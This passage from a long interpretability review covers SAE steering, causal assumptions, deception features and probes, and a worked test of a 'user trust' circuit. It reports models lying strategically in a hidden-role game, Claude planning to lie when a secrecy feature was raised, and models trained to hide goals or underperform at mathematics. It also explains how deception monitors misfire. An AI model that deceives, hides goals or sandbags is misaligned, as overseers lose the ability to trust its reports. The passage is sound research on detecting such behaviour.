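Better labels are only weakly associated with better steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by automated interpretability score and by how well their features steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs. When they kept only the features that affected the output most, the correlation was about zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing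 the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

A failed steering test does not refute a detection label. If turning up a "true statements" feature does not make a model more truthful, the feature may still detect true statements very well. The failure does refute the causal label "turning this feature up makes the model more truthful", provided that the researcher tried suitable layers and strengths. The feature could also be necessary for truthfulness without being sufficient, and testing that would require an ablation.

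### Separate features with overlapping effects

Steering can also change several other concepts along with the intended one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences in which they controlled four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The features looked well separated by the usual measures because most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

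They then steered the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed:

steering selectivity = size of the change in the target concept ÷ total size of the changes in the other concepts

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve settings, and 0.62 in the other. With eight other values that could change, such as "past tense" and "passive voice", a score of 0.25 means they change about half as much as the target on average. Some individual features scored much higher, so selective steering is possible for some concepts.

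Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interference between features. A feature can have side effects even when it acts independently of other features.

Mueller and colleagues used only four concepts and simple generated sentences, and they set each feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. A lower setting might be more selective. Still, the experiment shows that even if a feature responds to only one concept, steering it may change others. Researchers who claim that steering a feature changes only one concept should measure the other concepts too.

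### A hallucination feature that made answers worse

A feature that distinguishes things a model knows about from things it doesn't could help reduce hallucinations, because the model could decline to answer when the feature indicates ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues found such features in 2024, and *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) looked for one in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A probe reached 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant.

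Steering this feature did not help the model decide when to decline. Vicentino then ablated 200 features together (0.3% of the dictionary). The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than for random sets of 200, which would normally count as strong evidence of success. But the ablation had made the model invent more answers. When another language model checked the answers, the share of wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 8% to 0%.

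The random sets were a suitable baseline for testing whether these particular features mattered, but testing whether the features did what the researcher wanted required checking the answers. The model also gave few correct answers to begin with, so improving its judgment was difficult in this setting.

Other directions may work better. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" and measured how often they declined questions they had previously answered wrongly. The rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when the wrong answer had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model had repeated the same one. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt. "Makes the model decline when it is unsure" is therefore a better-supported label for this direction than "corrects hallucinations".

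### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Every causal test relies on assumptions that its score cannot check. Patching along a direction shows that a model uses the direction only if the patch does not open a new route. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to write such assumptions down, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. They ask authors to do five things:

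1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. Test each main assumption, show how the conclusion depends on it, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

For a circuit found by patching, the list of assumptions might include three that a high faithfulness score does not establish: the circuit includes every route to the answer, patching opens no new routes, and the chosen score captures the behaviour.

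Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to show that such lists are missing. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three did so in part. In a larger set of 30 papers, 19 did this under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Two people coded the set of 30 using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but such a section would normally be in the main text, which they did not read. They agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu do not claim to have measured how common the problem is, and they argue that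 causal claims need stated assumptions regardless of how many papers omit them.

Lin and Liu also answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. The second is that formal rules are premature. They reply that authors may use any causal framework and need only state the assumptions their experiments already rely on. The third is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and tests, but this depends on reviewers having the time and knowledge.

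The refusal direction shows how the rule could help. A list of assumptions might have included the claim that refusals of harmful requests are representative of refusals in general. Showing that this was false still required ablating the direction and trying incomplete or impossible requests. But with the assumption written down, readers would have known to run that experiment, and to narrow the label to "refusal of harmful requests" if the assumption failed.

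## A hard case: features and probes labelled "deception"

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so researchers could check the refusal direction against what the models wrote. Deception is harder to recognise because the same sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a joke, depending on what the speaker believes and what the listener understands. Anyone who tests a "deception" label therefore has to choose a definition first, and the published definitions classify even ordinary cases differently.

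### Three definitions and six cases

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compare several definitions of deception before giving their own. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. Ward and colleagues define it as intentionally communicating something one doesn't believe. DeLeeuw and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about a model's beliefs, so they look for output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading and lacks transparency.

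The table applies simplified versions of these definitions to a student who tells her teacher "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", and to some related cases.

| Case | Causes false beliefs for gain | Asserts what the speaker doesn't believe | Misleads, whatever the speaker believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: the student invents the surgery to excuse late work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest error: her brother made it up and she believes him | No | No | Yes |
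| Sarcasm: "Oh sure, I just love writing essays all night" | No | Only if one takes the words literally | No, if the teacher notices the tone |
| Actor's line: an actor playing the student says the sentence | No | Only if reciting a line counts as asserting it | No |
| Bluff: a player in a game denies her secret role | Yes | Yes, unless moves in a game are not assertions | Yes |
| Concealment: she hands in a copied essay and says nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

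Only the lie clearly counts as deception under all three definitions. The honest error may matter most in practice, because language models often state falsehoods with no sign of having the correct information. A detector that fires on every false statement would do very well under the definition that ignores belief, but would raise frequent false alarms under the other two.

Test sets can count honest errors as deception. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) audited DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that the model was supposedly hiding. In one scenario, a client asks the model to show a tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The prompt omits the fact that the client never made the donation, but the judge scoring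 the answers is given that fact, and the expected response is a refusal. A model that presents the certificate has made an honest error, but the benchmark counts it as deception.

Concealment causes the opposite problem, because a detector of false statements isn't designed to catch it. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) uses a definition from US fraud law, which covers hiding an important fact as well as misstating one. In 159 scenarios based on court cases, 20 language models committed fraud by concealment more often than by misrepresentation. One scenario tests whether a model will hide regulatory investigations from clients. Anthropic acknowledges that lie detectors score only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

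### Anthropic's deception features

Templeton and colleagues found several features in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on text about secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, or biding one's time. The published examples are mostly about people, such as a man who keeps quiet for nearly ten years while wanting revenge. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format of users' chats with Claude.

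When Templeton and colleagues raised the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user. This is good evidence that the feature can produce deceptive behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feature is active whenever Claude deceives someone. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying", and write that the features they found are plausibly useful for safety but haven't been shown to be.

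They also tried to correct an untruthful answer. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although it has no way of forgetting. They noticed that a feature labelled as relating to internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

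Whether the first answer was a lie depends on the definition. It was misleading, so it counts as a lie under a definition that ignores belief. Calling it a lie in the stricter sense requires evidence that Claude represented its claim as false when it made it. Claude's later explanation suggests that it had the relevant knowledge, but not that it used this knowledge the first time. The useful feature had a label about dilemmas, so someone who monitored only the features labelled "deception" could have missed it.

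### Lying in a game

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested more directly whether such features fire when a model itself lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. The prompt gives the model the role of Fascist Leader and an invented record of five rounds. In the sixth round, two other players demand to know whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the model would probably lose the game if it answered honestly.

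DeLeeuw and colleagues found that all 38 models they tested lied at least once. They then used an SAE for Gemma 2 to examine lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature about secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

Steering did no better. In a version of the game about snails and slugs, they adjusted more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B using an SAE from the company Goodfire. The model, playing the chief slug, kept claiming to be a snail even when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its lowest or highest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some concepts.

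There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but made the output much less coherent. Raising the feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies, although that label is only about grammar and formal style. Only the feature labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to a prompt that didn't otherwise lead to lying, which gives this deception label some causal support.

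The samples are small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Lying "at least once" is also an easy standard to meet. A model that lies in 20% of games has a 99.9% chance of lying at least once in 30 games. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. Steering tests need repeated trials for the same reason. If suppressing a feature cut the rate of lying from 90% to 45%, that would be an important result, but a single trial would still end in a lie nearly half the time.

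The labels of the inactive features may still fit text about deception, since the answer "I am a Liberal" is not about deception. The results are evidence only against treating these features as signs that the model itself is deceiving. However, the prompt describes the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections". If the features were also inactive on that line, their labels would be doubtful even as descriptions of text. Tests of this kind should therefore report feature activations on the prompt and the answer separately.

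The secrecy feature might fire in any game with secret roles, including when the model really is a Liberal and says so. Comparing games with the model in each role would show whether the feature responds to the lie or to the setting.

A more basic objection is that bluffing in an assigned role may not be deception. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and few people would call a friend a liar for bluffing in a party game. The other players are also simulated, and whoever wrote the prompt knows the model's role, so nobody ends up with a false belief. This is a serious problem under Park and colleagues' definition. Still, the model was free to tell the truth, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in one version of the game. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about strategic falsehoods within a role, but much weaker evidence about models deceiving their users.

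DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success with unlabelled features. Using 149 prompts about insider trading, they found that average activations separated cases where Llama made the trade from cases where it refused. But a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it. The features that differed most included "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", so the activations may only have reflected whether a trade took place.

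### A conclusion about experience that rests on the labels

A doubtful label can also affect what researchers conclude from a successful steering experiment. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted models to focus on their own processing and then asked them about experience. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B using features whose labels concerned deception and role-play. The model claimed to have experiences more often when they turned these features down, and rarely when they turned them up.

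This is striking because one might expect a claim of experience to be the role-play. The argument for taking the claims more seriously has three steps:

1. The features make the model less honest.
2. Turning them down therefore makes it more honest.
3. With the features turned down, it claims experience more often, so these claims are more honest than its denials.

The first step depends on the labels. Berg and colleagues supported this step by showing that turning the features down also made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA. That is relevant evidence, but TruthfulQA scores can change for other reasons. For example, they fell when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, which nobody had labelled "honesty". Another reason for caution is that, in the Secret Agenda study, suppressing deception features in the same Llama model did not make it honest about its role. The two studies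 don't necessarily contradict each other, because they may have used different features, suppression strengths and tasks.

The features might instead respond to fiction, or to the way chatbots talk about themselves. Turning them down could then make the model write more like a person, and people usually say they have experiences. One way to test this is to ask the steered model other personal questions with known answers, such as whether it ate breakfast today. A more honest model should say no. If the steered model says yes, "makes the model write like a person" is a better label for the effect than "deception" is for the features.

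Even if the labels are right, a sincere report can be false. For example, the student who believes her brother's false claim about the surgery is sincere when she repeats it. Making a model more honest would bring its reports closer to what it represents as true about itself, but that representation could be wrong. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features for consciousness and emotion, which a model might use when telling someone it has no emotions.

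### Probes that fired on sarcasm

Researchers choose the examples of deception used to train a probe, so they at least know what they trained it to detect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two sets of examples. One set paired simple facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other contained short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie.

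They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. These results are excellent, but ordinary chat contains few of the cases on which definitions of deception disagree, so a low false-positive rate there is little evidence of how the probes classify those cases.

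Gupta and colleagues tested the same probes on such cases. They had the model say false things openly, as sarcasm or in a game of "wrong answers only", or speak as a character who didn't know better. They also had it recite lies from the role-plays. In one example, the model is an actor rehearsing a scene, and the user asks it to say the line about the grandmother's surgery. All of these responses counted as honest, so any that a probe flagged as deceptive were false positives.

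| Honest responses | False-positive rate, probe trained on facts | False-positive rate, probe trained on role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals and recited lines | 87% to 100% | 87% to 100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| An alien's remarks, paraphrased lies and translated lies | Below 36% | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive. They suggest that the probes respond to role-play, false information or text related to deception. The results are strong evidence against the label "intends to deceive" for these probes. Gupta and colleagues don't extend the conclusion to other probes or models.

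It is less clear what the probes do detect. The paraphrased and translated lies also contain false information in a text about deception, but they caused far fewer alarms. Perhaps it matters that the actor speaks the lie in the first person without comment. Paraphrases and translations often came with remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version", which could lower the score because it is averaged over all the tokens in a response. The alien's low rate may have a simpler cause, since its answer in the published example, that Russia is the largest country, is true.

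The role-play probe's training also helps explain its mistakes. In its deceptive examples, the model spoke as a character who lies, as it does in a recital. Nothing in those examples would have taught the probe to treat the two differently. A direct way to address this would be to add recited lines as honest examples, then test the probe on a different kind of performance.

The peasant example also raises the question of whose beliefs count. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (2026), Ghosh asked models to speak as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the readings of truth probes shifted in the same direction. A detector that looked for disagreement between the answer and such a probe might therefore find no lie. But removing the truth directions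 reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%, so the probe readings are a poor guide to why the model answered as it did.

### FAR.AI's target: knowing falsehoods

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, chose a narrower concept that is easier to test. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model asserts while believing it to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

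- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example through the result of a search.
- The model gives one answer when asked neutrally and the opposite answer under pressure.
- The model learned the fact in training, and could not have done well in training without it.

The definition leaves out intent, misleading truths and concealment. It also counts some true statements as knowing falsehoods. For example, a model might wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and say "Canberra" to mislead someone.

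Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them with a knowing falsehood. Nearly all the training falsehoods are of the kind that anyone could recognise from the conversation. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which gives four combinations:

| | The model says "Yes" | The model says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier answer was honest | Honest | Knowing falsehood |
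| Its earlier answer was deceptive | Knowing falsehood | Honest |

This is the four-group design applied to lying. A probe that responds only to an earlier lie, or only to the word "Yes", will do no better than chance if the groups are the same size. But the design doesn't deal with sarcasm or recited lines, and the definition leaves open whether these count as assertions. FIBS also includes lies from deception games, so a bluff can count as a knowing falsehood. One of its sources is built from MASK, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues criticise for conflating deception with following instructions to play a role.

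Hollinsworth and colleagues compared simple linear probes with more flexible ones that combine information across many tokens and layers. Results improved with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when an agent was secretly working on a task its user had not requested.

A test is more informative about the label's meaning when the transcript can't reveal whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny having this goal. They compared its denials with identical denials from a model that had no such goal. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It can't have relied on the wording, so this result is much better evidence for "knowing falsehood" than success on ordinary lies would be.

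The results across all eight models with hidden goals were more mixed. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The probes therefore detect something real here, but they had no clear advantage over another method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny a lie when asked. That method's median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe.

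Hollinsworth and colleagues think the probe may be right about the mathematics model. After a series of checks, they argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when asked. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. This extra evidence makes their argument reasonable. If they are right, the probe would be correcting the researchers' label, as the thermometer corrected the sense of touch. But researchers need to be careful with this argument, because if they can explain every miss by deciding that the model didn't believe it was lying, no result can count against the probe.

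Belief also seems to depend on the role the model is playing. The Bird Labs model behaved normally with customers on the free tier. When they asked about its hidden goal, it still denied having one, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials, compared with 94% for business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, a probe could work as intended and still miss a dangerous goal because the persona that holds it isn't active.

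Probes also did well on questions about politically sensitive topics, where models developed in China sometimes repeat official falsehoods. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The test used only answers that another language model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which probably made it easier.

Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that it is hard to tell strategic deception from a reflexive response to cues in the prompt. Focusing on known falsehoods lets researchers test a probe without first telling the two apart, but it doesn't solve the problem. A model could represent an official claim as false and still repeat it out of habit, with no plan to mislead. A probe that detected this would be correctly labelled "knowing falsehood" but not "strategic deception".

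### Transfer to other kinds of lies

Other studies have found that probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports tests on five small models and three datasets. On new examples from the dataset used in training, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other datasets it was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, and in 11 of the 30 comparisons the probe tended to give honest texts higher scores than deceptive ones. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports a similar reversal on at least one unfamiliar dataset for each of the five linear probes tested.

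A reversal suggests that the probe may have learned something, such as text length, that accompanies lies in one dataset and honest answers in another. The probe being too weak would probably not explain the reversal by itself.

Training a separate probe for each kind of deception doesn't fully solve the problem. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) tried this for sixteen kinds. Only eight of the sixteen probes were among the three best at detecting the kind they were designed for. A label such as "lies of omission" may therefore describe a probe's training examples better than it describes what the probe has learned.

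In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. When they prompted models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But the detectors that relied on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had learned to lie through training. Seven of the hidden-goal models in the FAR.AI study come from this work, so the FAR.AI probes improved considerably on the earlier results for some of the same models. Their larger and more varied training set may be one reason. The FAR.AI team also kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning, which makes the labels more reliable but may leave out less clear-cut lies.

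FAR.AI has since released *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in several domains. More data will help only if researchers agree on how to label it, or at least explain how they labelled it. Almost all of the roughly 25 participants at a FAR.AI workshop on deception in February 2026 supported having researchers state how they determined whether a model was lying.

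### How many alarms would be correct

Even a probe with the right label and very good scores can produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it monitors 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive, it would be expected to flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 that are not.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
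|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general:

share of correct alarms = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all responses that are deceptive. If it were one in ten instead of one in 1,000, about 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Test sets often contain as many deceptive responses as honest ones, and on such a set 99% of the alarms would be correct. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

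A probe can still be useful when only 9% of its alarms are correct. A reviewer who reads only the 1,094 flagged responses will see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and can skip almost 99% of the material. But an alarm doesn't prove that the model was lying, and it would be wrong to punish a model automatically for each one. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,000 honest responses with no false alarms.

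Those honest responses also have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Suppose the 1% rate was measured on ordinary chat, but 1% of the honest responses in actual use are sarcastic remarks or recited lines, and the probe flags 90% of these. This adds about 890 false alarms, nearly doubling the total, and lowers the share of alarms that are correct from 9% to 5%.

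## A worked definition for "this circuit tracks user trust"

Trust is an attitude in a person's mind, but a language model receives only the person's words. Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit in a chat assistant "tracks user trust". The circuit and its results are imaginary, but choosing a fair test requires real research on how models represent their users and how to measure people's trust in machines.

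### What models represent about their users

Language models respond to who they think the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher.

In 2024, a research team built a dashboard that displayed a Llama 2 chat model's apparent picture of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let people edit it. Linear probes read these attributes from the model's activations with accuracies of 94% to 98%. To find out how much of this success the text alone could explain, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, placed each score between a floor and a ceiling:

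share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a simple classifier with limited information, in this case counts of short sequences in the conversation. The ceiling is the best score the full input allows. If the floor is 0.95 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.96 covers only a fifth of the range. For the dashboard's attributes, the floor was between 0.92 and 0.98, and every published reading accuracy lay within its margin of error. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

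A model can also encode something about its user without acting on it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes could partly read the gender of the name at the end of a prompt (0.72, where chance is 0.50), but the names had no effect on the model's answers.

The closest real study to the imaginary circuit is *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, by Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026). They gave three small models real conversations and asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including whether the user was sceptical or trusting of AI. They then trained a list of 128 numbers, computed from the model's activations, to reproduce the answers without the conversation. Steering these numbers from "sceptical" towards "trusting", or the reverse, changed at least 86% of the answers about trust in every model. Steering in random directions changed only 13% to 27%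 of answers across all attributes.

This is good evidence that the models form an estimate of the user's trust that researchers can change. But Holmov and colleagues used the models' own answers as the criterion, so the study doesn't test whether the estimates were right. The direction from sceptical to trusting was also nearly the same as the directions from adversarial to benign intent, from low to high tolerance of errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style (average cosine similarity 0.91). A circuit that tracks any of these could therefore be mistaken for one that tracks trust.

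"User trust" can mean the user's trust in the assistant or the assistant's trust in the user. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the assistant's trust in the user, which they define by whether the assistant acts on claims it can't verify. They acknowledge that their steering may also capture doubt or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Questionnaires, reliance and checking

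Research on automation usually treats trust as an attitude. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* calls dominant. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) groups measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Chat logs contain no physiological signals, so the researcher has to choose between questionnaires and behaviour.

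A typical questionnaire, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), asks people to rate six statements from 1 to 7, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI". Such scales may measure more than one thing. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski and Brühlmann tested the most widely used one on 1,485 people and found that trust and distrust were two separate factors rather than opposite ends of one scale.

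Behavioural measures record what people do with advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the agreement fraction, which is how often people's decisions match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests the weight of advice:

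weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who values a house at $200,000, sees an AI's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A long conversation may not include a decision like this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a user who accepts a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation, which may or may not count as reliance.

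Another behavioural measure is whether people check an answer, on the theory that they check less when they trust the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether people moved their mouse over a chatbot's citations. Participants did so for 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and checking was associated with lower trust ratings.

### How the measures disagree

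*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's ratings of an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings account for only about 18% of the variation. It also reports negative correlations within individual conditions, so even this modest link is uncertain.

The conflict is clearer in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), an experiment in which 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a language model. Highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high made people agree with it more often. Showing its uncertainty about each reasoning step made people check outside sources less, but did not make them agree more. A researcher who measured trust by agreement would conclude that the highlighting increased it, while one who measured trust by how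 little people checked would conclude that showing uncertainty for each step did.

People's accounts of how they check answers may not match what they do either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, and 51% said they do so selectively. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on sources less than 25% of the time on every system tested. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so this gap suggests a mismatch but doesn't establish one.

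Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) admitted that opening sources can feel like too much effort, so not checking may reflect laziness rather than trust. If the researcher counted every unchecked answer in the study by Ding and colleagues as trusted, about 90% would qualify. People may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that people can make the same decision to rely on a machine whether or not they find it trustworthy.

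### Three claims about user trust

The label on the imaginary circuit could mean any of these:

- **The circuit predicts the user's actual trust.** The criterion is a questionnaire that the user fills in.
- **The circuit carries the model's estimate of that trust.** The criterion is the model's answers to questions about the user, as in the study by Holmov and colleagues.
- **The circuit carries the model's expectation that the user will comply.** Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, have models write the user's next message. A researcher could use the share of these messages that accept the advice as the criterion.

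In most conversations all three will be high or low together, so the researcher needs conversations in which they differ:

| Conversation | Actual trust | Model's estimate | Expected compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user thanks the assistant warmly but privately doubts its answers | Low | High | High |
| "I think you're wrong, but my manager says I have to do what you suggest" | Low | Low | High |
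| "I'm sure you're right, but I can't afford it" | High | High | Low |

A circuit that predicts actual trust should fire only for the user who can't afford to follow the advice. A circuit that represents the model's estimate of trust should also fire for the private doubter. A circuit for expected compliance should fire for the doubter and the employee, but not for the user who can't afford to follow the advice. The entries for the model are guesses, so the researcher would have to confirm them by questioning the model.

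No circuit can predict actual trust perfectly. If a trusting user and a doubting user have word-for-word identical conversations, the model's activations are identical too. The circuit can at most predict trust from clues in the text.

### Filling in the specification

The researcher wants to warn people who trust the assistant too much, so she tests the claim about actual trust. Before running the test, she fills in the seven-part specification:

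| Part | Entry for "this circuit tracks user trust" |
|---|---|
| Component | Eight named attention heads in a named model. The circuit's activation is their combined output along a stated direction, averaged over the user's last message |
| Concept | The user's attitude that they can depend on the assistant's answers. This excludes politeness, agreement, obedience and the assistant's trust in the user |
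| Population of inputs | Real English conversations in which adults ask for practical advice and which played no part in finding the circuit |
| Criterion | The six-statement questionnaire, which users complete privately afterwards. An average of 5 or more is high trust, and 3 or less is low |
| Threshold | The activation that best separates high from low trust in 100 other conversations |
| Tolerated error | The circuit fires in at least 80% of high-trust conversations and at most 25% of low-trust ones |
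| Rival explanations | Politeness and agreement. When both groups are equally polite and agreeable, the circuit must still fire at least 30 percentage points more often for high trust |

Some of these choices make the test easier. For example, the researcher leaves out users with average ratings between 3 and 5, who are the hardest cases, so her result won't apply to people with mixed feelings.

The test uses real conversations, even though they make it harder, because a probe can score well on explicit statements and poorly on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts in which users stated an attribute outright, such as "I don't really trust AI answers". Averaged over all 13 attributes, these probes had an F1 of at least 0.98 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34.

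### A good score and a failed label

The researcher collects 400 conversations, half of them high-trust according to the questionnaire. The circuit fires in 170 of the 200 high-trust conversations and 40 of the 200 low-trust ones:

sensitivity = 170 ÷ 200 = 85%

false-positive rate = 40 ÷ 200 = 20%

share of firings that are correct = 170 ÷ 210 = 81%

The circuit meets both limits on error, and many researchers would report the label at this point. But people who trust an assistant probably also tend to thank it and agree with it, so she collects another 200 conversations in which the high-trust and low-trust groups are equally polite and agreeable. The circuit fires in 60 of the 100 high-trust conversations and 52 of the 100 low-trust ones.

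The label fails because the gap between the groups has fallen from 65 percentage points to 8, below the 30 required by the specification. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 22 points.

To see what the circuit responds to instead, the researcher divides the matched conversations by wording:

| | Polite and agreeable | Neither | Total |
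|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 49 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Low trust | 47 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 52 of 100 |

effect of trust = ½ × [(98% − 94%) + (22% − 10%)] = 8 points

effect of wording = ½ × [(98% − 22%) + (94% − 10%)] = 80 points

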